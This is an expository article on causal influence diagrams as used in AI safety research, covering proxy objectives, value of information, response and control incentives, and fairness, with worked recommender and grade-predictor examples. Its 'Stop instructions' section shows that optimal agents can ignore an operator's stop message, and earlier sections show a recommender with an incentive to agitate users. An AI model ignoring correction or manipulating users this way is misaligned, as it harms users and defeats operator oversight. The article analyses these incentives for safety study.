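# Causal influence diagrams: actions, proxy outcomes and side effects in models of agents

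## Decision graphs: actions, proxies, other outcomes and utility

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision and its causes and effects. Its nodes stand for variables: the action an agent chooses, the facts available to the agent beforehand, the outcomes that follow, and the utility that the agent maximises. Arrows into the action stand for information, and all other arrows stand for causal influence. Decision analysts invented influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. AI safety researchers now use a causal version mainly to predict what a system will do when given an objective.

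Such predictions matter because designers can rarely give an agent exactly the goal they have in mind. Instead they give it a proxy, a measured outcome that stands in for what they value, as clicks might stand in for a reader's interest. Designers don't have to list the facts and intermediate steps that are relevant to the proxy, because an agent that maximises well will find and exploit them anyway, whether or not the designer would approve. However, the agent has no reason to protect outcomes that matter to the designer but don't affect the proxy. The arrows in the graph are enough to determine much of what the designer must specify and what the agent will take care of on its own.

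### A recommender that maximises clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that picks posts to show to a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching the user's interests, not by influencing the user's opinions. The following simple example of this kind uses invented numbers.

The recommender chooses whether to show plain or heated posts (D), and the user then either becomes agitated (O = 1) or stays calm (O = 0). The probability of agitation is 0.1 after plain posts and 0.6 after heated posts. Plain posts bring 4 clicks and heated posts bring 3, and agitation adds 5 clicks in either case. Expected clicks are 4 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 for plain posts and 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 for heated posts. A recommender that maximises expected clicks will therefore show heated posts, because the extra clicks from agitated users outweigh the click lost by not showing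 plain posts.

The designer also values clicks, but counts each agitated user as a loss of ten clicks. The designer's value is clicks minus 10·O, which is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 for plain posts and 6 − 6 = 0 for heated posts, so the designer prefers plain posts.

In the graph of this case, arrows run from the posts to both agitation and clicks, and from agitation to clicks. Another arrow runs from clicks to the agent's utility, which equals the number of clicks. Arrows also run from clicks and agitation to the designer's value. Agitation therefore affects the agent's utility only through clicks, but it also affects the designer's value directly.

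In a variant without the arrow from agitation to clicks, plain posts get 4 clicks and heated posts get 6, whatever the user's mood. The probabilities of agitation stay the same. The designer's value is 4 − 1 = 3 for plain posts and again 6 − 6 = 0 for heated ones.

| | Plain posts | Heated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agitation | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected clicks, agitation adds clicks | 4.5 | 6 |
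| Designer's value, agitation adds clicks | 3.5 | 0 |
| Expected clicks, agitation has no effect on clicks | 4 | 6 |
| Designer's value, agitation has no effect on clicks | 3 | 0 |

In both versions the recommender shows heated posts, earns six clicks on average and agitates six users in ten, and the designer gains nothing. These results don't distinguish the two systems, but agitation plays a different role in each. In the original case it is part of how the recommender gets its clicks, while in the variant it is a side effect, meaning that the action changes it but does not affect the agent's utility through it. A designer needs to know which it is to repair the system.

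### Nodes, arrows and policies

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, so no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. It can represent feedback between two quantities only as a process that unfolds over time. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of prices and quantities in a market, which influence each other. A modeller can redraw this loop as a sequence of prices and quantities at successive dates.

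The graph has decision nodes, utility nodes and other nodes, which are called either structure nodes or chance nodes. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The recommender graph therefore has separate nodes for clicks and utility, because the designer's value depends on clicks and the clicks node needs an arrow to it. The designer's value is an ordinary structure node, so it can affect which action is best for the agent only if some path leads from it to a utility node.

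An arrow into a decision, unlike the other arrows, is an information link, which shows only what the decision-maker will know when she chooses. Shachter's example is a person choosing a holiday activity. The weather influences the forecast, the forecast has an arrow into the choice, and her satisfaction depends on both the weather and the activity. No arrow runs from the weather to the choice, because she must put down a deposit before she knows what the weather will be. Shachter warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what the decision "depends upon". Everything in the diagram bears on what she ought to choose, including how much she dislikes rain.

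The modeller has to choose which information links to draw. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the standard reinforcement learning set-up, in which an agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards. If the agent already knows how its environment works, one link from the current state to the current action is enough, because earlier states and rewards add no useful information. If the agent has to learn how the environment works, they are evidence about it, so the diagram also needs links from them to the action.

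A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, possibly with some private randomness. The recommender above observes nothing, so its policy is a choice between plain and heated posts, or a random choice between them. If it could see whether the user was logging in by day or by night, it would have four deterministic policies: always plain, always heated, plain by day and heated by night, and the reverse. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, summed over all utility nodes if there are several. A problem can have more than one optimal policy, so the formal tests of what an agent will respond to or try to control depend on what all optimal policies have in common.

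Most of the theory deals with a single decision. It can also apply to a long task, because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision made at the start.

After training, a system's parameters are frozen and it receives no reward, yet it goes on acting as if it were maximising the reward it had during training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues grant that the agent's utility is then "a kind of fiction". They justify it on practical grounds, arguing that if treating the system as a maximiser predicts its behaviour well, the diagram is a good model of it. They also concede that this perspective is of little help in understanding a system's limited reasoning power or its weakness to adversarial inputs.

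### From decision analysis to causal models

Early influence diagrams addressed a limitation of decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of choices and events. In 1973 a group of analysts set out to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the information that the Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. There were too many scenarios for a conventional tree, as Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*. The group first saw the diagram as a way to build smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess, and later found that it also helped analysts, experts and policy makers communicate. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their founding paper, also stress that computers can process the diagram and that people with no technical training can understand it.

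Artificial intelligence researchers paid less attention to influence diagrams at first. In the historical note *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl (2005) attributes this to the original diagrams' lack of a formal account of how to break a probability distribution into modules, make independencies explicit or compute with them efficiently. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, had such an account. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables, without decisions or utilities, whose arrows encode which variables are independent of which others.

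Those arrows need not be causal. Shachter shows this with a vehicle that needs a full fuel tank to complete its mission and has a gauge showing whether the tank is full. One graph has arrows from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. Another has an arrow from the gauge to the tank and one from the tank to the mission. Both graphs encode the same independencies, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish them. But they differ about what happens when someone moves the needle by hand, because the second graph, read causally, implies that pushing it to "full" would fill the tank.

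Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, compares the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. Giving the arrows causal meaning requires a further claim about what happens when someone intervenes. Dawid does this by adding a node for each variable that an outsider might set. The node's state shows whether the variable was left alone or forced to a particular value. A causal claim is then a claim about which other variables' distributions change with that state.

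Influence diagrams were always causal in part. A decision-maker who picks an action changes whatever lies downstream of it, so arrows leading away from a decision carry causal meaning. But an ordinary influence diagram, as Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out, does not settle what would happen if someone changed any of the other variables. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether an agent would act differently if, say, a user's background were different. Everitt and colleagues close it by assumption: every arrow between non-decision variables reflects the causal structure of the environment. (Whether a given drawing deserves that trust is a matter of some dispute.)

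The final step was to put Pearl's structural models inside the diagram. The statistician Philip Dawid sketched this combination in 2002 as the "functional influence diagram", and Everitt and colleagues gave it a formal definition and its present name, the structural causal influence model. A parallel line of work began with Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, whose diagrams assign decisions and utilities to several agents at once. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places the newer single-agent and multi-agent structural models in that tradition. Single-agent diagrams are still in use, for example as the formal language of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

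### Structural causal influence models

A causal influence diagram shows which variables may enter which functions, but it doesn't specify the functions or the probabilities, which belong to the underlying model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this for causal diagrams in general. Many models can therefore share one graph, and whatever follows from the graph alone holds for every model with that graph. For example, the recommender graph would be the same whether agitation added fifty clicks or removed two.

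A structural causal influence model supplies the missing numbers. It consists of

- a causal influence diagram;
- one exogenous variable for each node, standing for the factors that the model leaves out;
- a function for every node except the decision, which fixes the node's value once its parents in the graph and its exogenous variable have theirs;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, under which they are independent of one another.

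All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, and everything else is deterministic. In the recommender case, we can imagine three types of user. One in ten becomes agitated whatever the posts, five in ten become agitated only after heated posts, and four in ten never do. The user's type is the exogenous variable for agitation, and it reproduces the probabilities of 0.1 after plain posts and 0.6 after heated ones. The number of clicks is then 4 + 5·O after plain posts and 3 + 5·O after heated ones. The decision has no function until the agent selects a policy, which completes the model and gives every variable a definite probability distribution.

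The independence condition rules out any unmodelled factor that affects two nodes. For example, if hot-tempered people became agitated more easily and also clicked more in any mood, the graph would need a node for temperament, with arrows to both agitation and clicks.

The probabilities also do not determine the types of user. If a user's reactions to plain and heated posts were instead statistically independent, 6 per cent of users would become agitated by either, 4 per cent by plain posts only, 54 per cent by heated posts only and 36 per cent by neither. The probabilities of agitation would still be 0.1 and 0.6, so no experiment that shows each user one kind of post could distinguish the two accounts. Yet they have different implications for individuals. On the first account, a user who became agitated after plain posts would certainly have become agitated after heated posts too, whereas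 on the second the probability is 0.6. Dawid regards this as a weakness of structural models, since models that fit the same observations can differ on what caused what in a particular case.

### Interventions and potential responses

Pearl sorts the questions we can ask of a causal model into three levels: what we can infer from an observation, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently.

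The second level uses the do-operator. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all other functions alone. X no longer depends on its usual causes, but its effects continue as before. Suppose the recommender is showing heated posts and an observer sees 8 clicks. A calm user would have produced 3, so the user is certainly agitated. Suppose instead that somebody overwrites the click counter with an 8. This doesn't change the user's mood, so the probability of agitation is still 0.6. In Carey's similar example, seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves it at 0.5.

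An intervention on agitation distinguishes the recommender from its variant. Let do(O = 0) be an outside measure that keeps every user calm. In the original case, heated posts would then earn 3 clicks and plain posts 4, so a recommender that chose its policy with this measure in place would switch to plain posts. In the variant, heated posts would still earn 6 clicks and plain posts 4, so the recommender would have no reason to change its policy.

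The third level requires potential responses. The potential response $O_{heated}$ is the value that O takes for a given user under do(D = heated), with that user's exogenous factors held fixed. If only heated posts upset a user, $O_{plain}$ is 0 and $O_{heated}$ is 1 for that user. Both values are well defined even though the user sees only one kind of post.

A nested potential response puts one such value inside another intervention. It isolates the part of an action's effect that travels through a particular variable. Suppose the agent's utility U is the number of clicks, and the recommender's policy is to show heated posts. Then $U_{O_{plain}}$ is the number of clicks that heated posts would earn from a user whose mood was as plain posts would have left it. To compute it, we find the mood a user would have after plain posts, set that user's mood to this value while showing heated posts,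 and count the clicks. The average is 3 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5, compared with the 6 clicks that heated posts actually earn. The difference of 2.5 clicks is what heated posts gain through agitation. Moving from plain to heated posts raises expected clicks by 1.5 in total, with a gain of 2.5 through agitation and a loss of 1 through everything else.

In the variant, the same calculation gives 6, because the user's mood doesn't affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues use this comparison to define what an agent has an incentive to control.

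However, nobody can observe a nested potential response directly, because it describes a user who sees heated posts but has the mood that plain ones would have produced. Carey acknowledges Thomas Richardson and James Robins's objection that estimating such quantities requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. The recommender's 3.5 avoids this problem only because the example stipulates the click formula. With real users, a designer would have to assume that no hidden trait affects both mood and clicking, or measure any such trait and add it to the graph.

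### Reading independence off the graph

The d-separation test uses only the graph to determine whether two variables must be independent given the values of a set of other variables, which may be empty. The set d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them, where a path may follow arrows in either direction.

An example from Shachter contains all the cases. A woman visiting a friend starts sneezing and fears she is catching a cold. Then she notices scratches on the furniture. A cat would explain the scratches and would also set off her allergy, which makes her sneeze. The arrows run from cat to scratches, from cat to allergy, from allergy to sneezing, and from cold to sneezing.

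Knowing the middle variable blocks a path that runs straight through it, such as the path from cat through allergy to sneezing. If she already knows that her allergy is acting up, learning that there is a cat gives her no further reason to expect sneezing. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path between its effects. Once she knows about the cat, she learns nothing more about her allergy from the scratches. The rule is reversed where two arrows meet. Allergy and cold both lead to sneezing, and the path between them is blocked as long as she knows nothing about sneezing or its effects. Once she sneezes, the path opens, because evidence for one explanation now counts against the other. The scratches, which had no bearing on whether she had a cold, now make a cold less likely. If she then sees the cat, the scratches no longer affect how likely a cold is.

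Dawid prefers an equivalent procedure that is easier to do by hand. The first step is to delete every variable that is neither part of the question nor a direct or indirect cause of something in it. The second is to join any two remaining variables that share an effect. The last is to drop the arrowheads and check whether a path connects the two variables in question without passing through the known ones. Before the sneeze, sneezing is deleted, which leaves cold unconnected to anything. After the sneeze, sneezing stays in the graph, so cold and allergy are joined as its two causes, and a path leads from cold through allergy and cat to the scratches.

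If the known variables d-separate two others, those two are independent in every model with that graph. If they do not, the two are dependent in at least one model with that graph and, as Carey notes, in almost all of them. Shachter gives an exception in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, but seeing either coin alone leaves the chance of winning at one half. Omitting an arrow is therefore a much stronger claim than including one, so a designer needs a good reason to leave one out.

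## Which facts the agent will take into account by itself

Suppose a recommender shows each user one post, about sport or news. Half of the users prefer sport and half prefer news. A post gets 4 clicks if it matches the user's preference and 1 if it doesn't. If the recommender can't observe the preference, it gets an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 clicks per user, whichever post it shows. If it can, it matches every user's preference and gets 4, and the designer doesn't have to write a rule about sport fans.

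Each account also has a colour, blue or green, which the site assigns at random. Seeing the colour does not increase expected clicks, so the recommender can ignore it. This follows from the arrows of the graph, whatever the numbers of clicks.

### Materiality and value of information

The value of information of a variable is the gain in best attainable expected utility from observing it before acting. For the preference this is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 clicks, and for the colour it is 0. In symbols, let $V^*(M)$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in a model $M$. The value of information of $X$ for a decision $D$ is then

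$$V^*(M_{X \to D}) - V^*(M_{X \not\to D}),$$

where $M_{X \to D}$ has an information link from $X$ to $D$ and $M_{X \not\to D}$ lacks it. An observation that the agent already has is material if this difference is positive. For a variable that the agent doesn't see, Everitt and colleagues add the link and ask whether the observation would be material. The method works only for variables that the action doesn't affect, since a link from an effect of the action back to the action would close a loop.

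Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and decision analysts also call it the value of clairvoyance. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) points out that a difference in dollar values only approximates what the information is worth. This isn't a problem here, because the agent's objective is expected utility.

The value of an observation depends on what else the agent sees. Suppose the recommender can see a user's browsing history, which indicates the right preference 80 per cent of the time. If it sees only the history, expected clicks rise by 0.9, to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If it already sees the preference itself, the history doesn't raise expected clicks any further.

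Two facts can also be useful only together. For example, the site might store a code for each user, which is 1 for sport fans with blue accounts and news fans with green ones, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the users with either code prefer sport, so the code doesn't help by itself, and neither does the colour, which is random. Together they reveal the preference exactly, so a recommender that sees the code but not the preference gains 1.5 clicks from also seeing the colour.

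### The graphical test

An observation is nonrequisite if the action and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the action. Writing $Pa^D$ for everything the agent observes and $U^D$ for the downstream utilities, the condition for an observation $X$ is

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Any other observation is requisite. In the original recommender graph, the colour's only arrow leads to the choice of post. Its only path to utility runs through that choice, which is known, so the path is blocked and the colour is nonrequisite. The preference is requisite because it has its own arrow to clicks, which nothing blocks. If the recommender sees the code instead of the preference, a path opens from colour through code and preference to clicks, because the code is a known common effect of colour and preference. The colour is then requisite,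 which agrees with the numbers.

The test is sound, meaning that an observation it rules out is useless in every model with that graph. Suppose the action and the other observations d-separate $X$ from the utilities downstream of the action. Then, once the action and the values of the other observations are fixed, learning $X$ doesn't change the probabilities of those utilities. For given values of the other observations, the same action is therefore best whatever the value of $X$, so the agent can choose without observing $X$. Utilities that are not downstream of the action don't affect the choice, because no action changes them.

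Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. Several links can be deleted at once, which would not be safe if we judged the observations by their numerical value. For example, if the agent observes two perfect copies of the user's preference, removing either one alone loses no clicks, but removing both loses 1.5. The graphical test keeps both copies because each still has an open path to clicks through the user's preference when the other is observed.

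The reduction also makes good policies easier to find. A recommender that sees preference and colour has four possible situations and two posts, hence sixteen deterministic policies. Without the colour it has four. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, note that the saving grows exponentially. (All this assumes a fixed environment; an agent that must cope with changed environments may need to know more.)

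### What completeness adds

The test is also complete for a single decision. If an observation is requisite, it is material in at least one model with that graph, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more observations.

This needs its own proof, because an open path guarantees only that utility can depend statistically on the observation, not that the observation would ever change the agent's choice. Suppose that owners of blue accounts click one extra time on any post they are shown. Colour now has an arrow to clicks and helps to predict them, but the best post for each user is unchanged, so colour is requisite but immaterial. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof. According to them, an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 has this gap.

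For the observation to matter, the graph must contain a directed path from the action to some utility and an open path from the observation to the same utility. In the simplest model where it does matter, the variable at the source of the open path is a coin toss, and every other variable along the path copies the result. Utility is 1 if the action matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent with the observation always scores 1, while an agent without it has to guess and averages 0.5. Where two arrows meet on the open path, the variable at the meeting point records whether its two neighbours agree, like the code in the recommender example, and the agent needs the observation to decode it.

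So "requisite" means only that the observation could be valuable. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest factor by which extra information could multiply an agent's best expected payoff in a decision tree, across all non-negative payoffs. In one of their examples, a buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one, and an inspection can at most double the expected payoff. The recommender's problem has the same structure, with two kinds of user and two posts. Seeing the preference multiplies its clicks by 1.6, and would double them if mismatched posts got no clicks.

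The graph can sometimes also rank facts by their value to the agent. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz (1996) showed how to order variables by information value from their positions in the diagram, without using any numbers. For example, if the browsing history is related to clicks only through the user's preference, knowing the history can't be more valuable than knowing the preference.

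### Response incentives

An agent may take account of facts it never observes. If a user's home town shapes her taste for sport, a recommender that observes only her taste will still show different posts to people from different towns. Everitt and colleagues define the term "response incentive" to cover such cases.

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if some intervention do(X = x) would change the action in at least one setting of the exogenous factors. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, so one optimal policy that doesn't is enough to rule out the incentive. For example, a recommender that sees only the account colour gets 2.5 clicks on average whatever it does. Showing sport to blue accounts and news to green ones is an optimal policy that responds to colour. But showing everyone sport is also optimal, so there is no response incentive on colour.

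To test a graph for a response incentive on $X$, one forms the minimal reduction and looks for a directed path from $X$ to the decision. If such a path exists, at least one model with that graph has a response incentive on $X$; otherwise, none does. The minimal reduction is also used to test for value of control, which is what the agent would gain by setting a variable itself.

There is always an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations, since the others are useless. If no path survives, $X$ has no causal route to the action under this policy, so changing $X$ never changes the action. This proves soundness, because one optimal policy that doesn't respond to $X$ is enough to rule out the incentive. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues show that if a path does survive, one can choose the functions in the model so that the path carries information that every optimal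 policy must use.

A negative result guarantees that the agent can do its best without responding to $X$. But if several policies tie for best, a trained system may still settle on one that responds to $X$, so the designer has to do more to rule that out.

### The grade predictor

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. In this hypothetical population, race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the quality of the student's education, which determines the grade, but gender affects none of these.

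Gender's only arrow leads to the prediction, so gender is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction removes its link. The link from high school stays because high school affects the grade through education. This leaves a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so race can have a response incentive even though it is not an input to the predictor. Gender is an input, but it cannot have a response incentive because its only link has been removed.

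Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. Every student from school A earns a grade of 80, and every student from school B earns 60. Three quarters of the first group attend school A, but only one quarter of the second group does. The university penalises the predictor by the square of its error. A predictor that is given the student's school can predict every grade exactly, and any other prediction would do worse. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race, through its effect on school, but not to gender.

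Race has no value of information for this predictor, because the school already determines the grade. If the university hides the school, the predictor can do no better than predict 70 for everyone, with an average squared error of 100. Its predictions then no longer respond to race, but race now has value of information. A predictor given race would predict 75 for the first group and 65 for the second, reducing the average squared error to 75.

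| | Predictor sees gender and high school | Predictor sees gender only |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information of race | None | Possible |
| Response incentive on race | Possible | None |
| Value of information of gender | None | None |
| Response incentive on gender | None | None |

Response incentives have an exact connection to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains it with a loan application. A fair algorithm gives the same output for an actual applicant as for the applicant as he would have been with a different protected attribute, such as gender. It isn't enough to change one word on the form, since gender may have influenced the other entries too. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$ if

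$$\Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid pa, a) = \Pr(D = d \mid pa, a)$$

for every decision $d$, all values $a$ and $a'$ of the attribute, and every set of observations $pa$ that can occur together with $a$. The left side is the probability that an individual with attribute $a$ and observations $pa$ would have received decision $d$ if the attribute had been $a'$.

Consider a student from the first group who attends school A and has a predicted grade of 80. If students like her had belonged to the second group, some of them would have gone to school B, and the predictor would have given them 60. The predictor is therefore counterfactually unfair with respect to race.

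Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. An older graphical result, due to Kusner and colleagues, shows that a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. In the original graph, such paths lead from both race and gender. A badly trained predictor could therefore discriminate on either, but discrimination can be necessary for accuracy only in the case of race.

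Hiding the high school removes the incentive but makes the predictor less accurate. It also means that anything correlated with race would be useful to the predictor. If somebody later adds applicants' postcodes to the data, and race influences where people live, the path from race to the prediction returns. Checking whether race has value of information is a way to spot this danger in advance.

### Stop instructions

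A designer hopes to find no response incentive on a protected attribute but wants one on a stop instruction, and the same tests show when it is missing. Carey and colleagues observe that some optimal policies ignore a corrective instruction if no causal path leads from the instruction to a material observation.

Suppose a recommender can either post, which earns 4 clicks, or pause, which earns nothing. On one day in ten, its operator sends a message telling it to stop. If the message has no effect on clicks, it is nonrequisite, like the account colour. Pausing would earn 4 fewer clicks, so every optimal policy posts even when the message arrives. Making sure that the message arrives would not change this.

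One remedy is to write the instruction into the objective. If the designer deducts 10 from the recommender's utility whenever it posts after a stop message, posting on such a day yields 4 − 10 = −6. The recommender then pauses on those days, and its expected utility is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Without seeing the message, it would do best to post every day, for an expected utility of 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3. The message is worth the difference, 0.6, and every optimal policy obeys it. But if the deduction were only 3, posting after a message would still yield 1, so the recommender would keep posting. The graph is the same in both cases. Passing the graphical test is therefore necessary for an agent to attend to a fact as the designer wants, but whether it does also depends on the numerical values in the model.

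An instruction can also matter because of what it reveals. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the test to a system that receives suggested actions from a human whose way of choosing them is fixed. The suggestions can have positive value of information because they are evidence about what the system's rewards will be. They can lose that value if the system gets the same information another way. If the stop message is useful only because the operator can see a fault in the site, a recommender that detects the fault itself has no further use for the message, because knowing about the fault blocks the only path from message to utility.

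An agent's objective can also lead it to take into account facts that its designers want it to ignore. Carey and colleagues describe a recruiter who tries to put forward candidates an employer will hire. If the employer's decisions depend on gender, the recruiter may have to treat men and women differently to maximise hires, even if nobody intended this.

### Several decisions

With more than one decision, deleting a useless link can make another link useless. Suppose an agent sees each user's preference and tags the user as "sport" or "news", then later picks a post with both the tag and the preference in view. The tag affects nothing except the choice of post. It is nonrequisite for that choice, because the preference already contains everything the tag could reveal. The preference at first looks requisite for the tag, because the tag influences the post and the post influences clicks.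 Once the link from tag to post is deleted, the tag affects no utility, so the agent no longer needs the preference to choose the tag. The modeller repeats the process until there are no nonrequisite links left, and the order of deletion doesn't change the result.

How far we can trust this procedure depends on what the agent remembers. Classical influence diagrams assume no forgetting, which means that the agent knows all its earlier decisions and observations whenever it makes a decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* contrasts this with sufficient recall, under which the agent remembers enough to choose optimally. Graphs with sufficient recall are called soluble. In a soluble graph, the modeller can order the decisions so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules the agent followed earlier, and then work backwards from the last decision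 to the first.

The formal definition adds a parent to each decision to represent the rule the agent uses there. It then requires an ordering of the decisions in which each decision and its observations d-separate the rules for earlier decisions from the utilities downstream of that decision.

van Merwijk and colleagues prove that in soluble graphs the repeated test is complete for facts about the environment. A link from such a fact to a decision survives the deletions if and only if the fact has positive value of information in some model with that graph. The coin-matching construction for one decision no longer suffices, because a later decision may be able to do the matching by itself. Their proof has to make the later decision depend on the earlier one.

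The following game shows how. A coin toss selects position 1 or 2 in a random two-digit binary code. The agent picks a position and sees the digit there, then names a position and a digit as its answer. It earns one point if the digit is correct for the position it names, and another if that position is the one the coin selected. An agent that sees the coin before picking can always earn both points. If it sees the coin only after picking but before answering, it will have picked the wrong position half the time. In those cases it does best to name the coin's position and guess the digit, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is therefore 1.75 points, a quarter of a point less than if it had seen the coin before picking.

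The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose an agent names two numbers in turn and scores if they match. The first number is requisite for the second choice, but the agent can plan to say "seven" both times, so it doesn't need to remember the first number.

Materiality is harder to determine in insoluble graphs. An example from Carey and colleagues can be pictured as a memory game. An agent sees a coin, writes a note, forgets the coin, then reads the note and calls heads or tails. The right way to read the note depends on the rule for writing it, since the agent might write "heads" to mean tails. The note is valuable because the agent is always right with it and right only half the time without it. But the earlier tests could neither establish nor rule out that a note in this position can be material.

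Forgetting also makes it harder to calculate what information could be worth. Berker and colleagues show that computing the largest possible gain from perfect information is NP-complete for an agent that remembers everything, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Under standard assumptions, computing the largest possible gain from restoring a forgetful agent's memory is in an even harder class.

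For insoluble graphs there is a more powerful test, which can also identify past decisions that the agent may safely forget. It is sound, so a designer can rely on it when it rules an observation out, but nobody has established whether it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary. If that condition fails throughout a graph, and every decision and observation passes the basic single-decision checks, then each observation is material in some model. The graph of the coin and the note is an example.

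They could not do the same for the remaining conditions, because an agent with several decisions can pass information from one to another. In one of their examples, the agent makes two intermediate decisions that are equal when a hidden bit is 0 and different when it is 1. At a later decision, it can recover the bit by comparing them, so observing the bit directly gives it no new information. Changing the model to conceal the bit works in some graphs, but they found no method that works in all of them. In June 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* described a procedure for detecting redundant observations and actions, but still listed a complete characterisation as an unsolved problem.

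## Which outcomes the agent steers and which it changes as side effects

An agent's action can change many outcomes, but only some of those changes help it towards its objective. To predict which outcomes the agent will steer, we need to know both which ones it would gain from controlling and which ones its actions can affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the potential gain alone is a poor predictor of behaviour. A chess program would gain a great deal from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if none of its moves could bring that about.

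### Value of control

The value of control of a variable is the gain in best attainable expected utility if the agent could set that variable as well as choose its action. In symbols, the agent may replace the variable's function with any function $g^X$ of the same parents, and the value of control is

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

In the recommender case, agitation adds five clicks, so a recommender that could set users' moods directly would agitate everyone. Its best choice would then be to show plain posts, which would get 4 + 5 = 9 clicks. Without that control it gets 6, so the value of control of agitation is 3. In the variant where mood doesn't affect clicks, the value of control is 0.

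The recommender that chooses between sport and news shows the flaw. It gets 2.5 clicks per user if it can't see their preferences, and would get 4 if it could turn everyone into a sport fan, so the preference has a value of control of 1.5. But no arrow leads from the post to the preference, so the recommender can't convert anyone, and this value of control has no effect on what it shows.

To test whether a variable can have value of control in a graph, one deletes the nonrequisite information links and looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues proved that this test is sound and complete. According to Carey, the only sound test before then was to look for such a path in the full graph. The colour of a user's account, for example, has a path to clicks through the choice of post, so the older test could not rule it out. The new test rules it out because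 the link from colour to that choice is nonrequisite and is deleted.

The causal path from a variable to the agent's utility may run through the agent's own decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes a Mr Jones who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, and also from making the forecast more accurate, because he would then water at better times. He can also see whether his newspaper has arrived, but controlling that would gain him nothing.

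Value of control is still useful as a warning, because the 1.5 clicks would give the recommender a reason to change users' tastes if an engineer later gave it a way to do so.

### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires both that the agent can affect a variable and that this effect matters to its utility. The definition compares two cases. In one, the agent acts optimally and everything follows from its action. In the other, the agent acts in the same way, but one variable takes the value that a different action would have given it. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative action $d$ and some possible set of observations $pa$ satisfy

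$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

The recommender observes nothing, so we can ignore $pa$. Its only optimal policy is to show heated posts, and the alternative is to show plain ones. Heated posts get 6 clicks, but they would get 3.5 if users' moods were as they would be after plain posts. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on agitation. In the variant, both figures are 6, so the recommender has no such incentive.

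*Incentives from a causal perspective* illustrates this with two imagined copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through users' moods and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes utility, the agent has an incentive to influence users' moods.

The definition requires only a difference in utility, which may be a gain or a loss. Suppose agitation removes five clicks instead of adding them, while heated posts bring 10 clicks of their own. Heated posts then earn 10 − 3 = 7 clicks and plain posts 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the recommender shows heated posts. Heated posts would earn 9.5 if they left users' moods as plain posts do. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on agitation, although the recommender only tolerates agitation and would calm its users if it had a separate way to do so. An incentive of this kind means that the agent's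 influence on the variable affects its utility, but whether it raises or lowers utility has to be worked out from the numbers.

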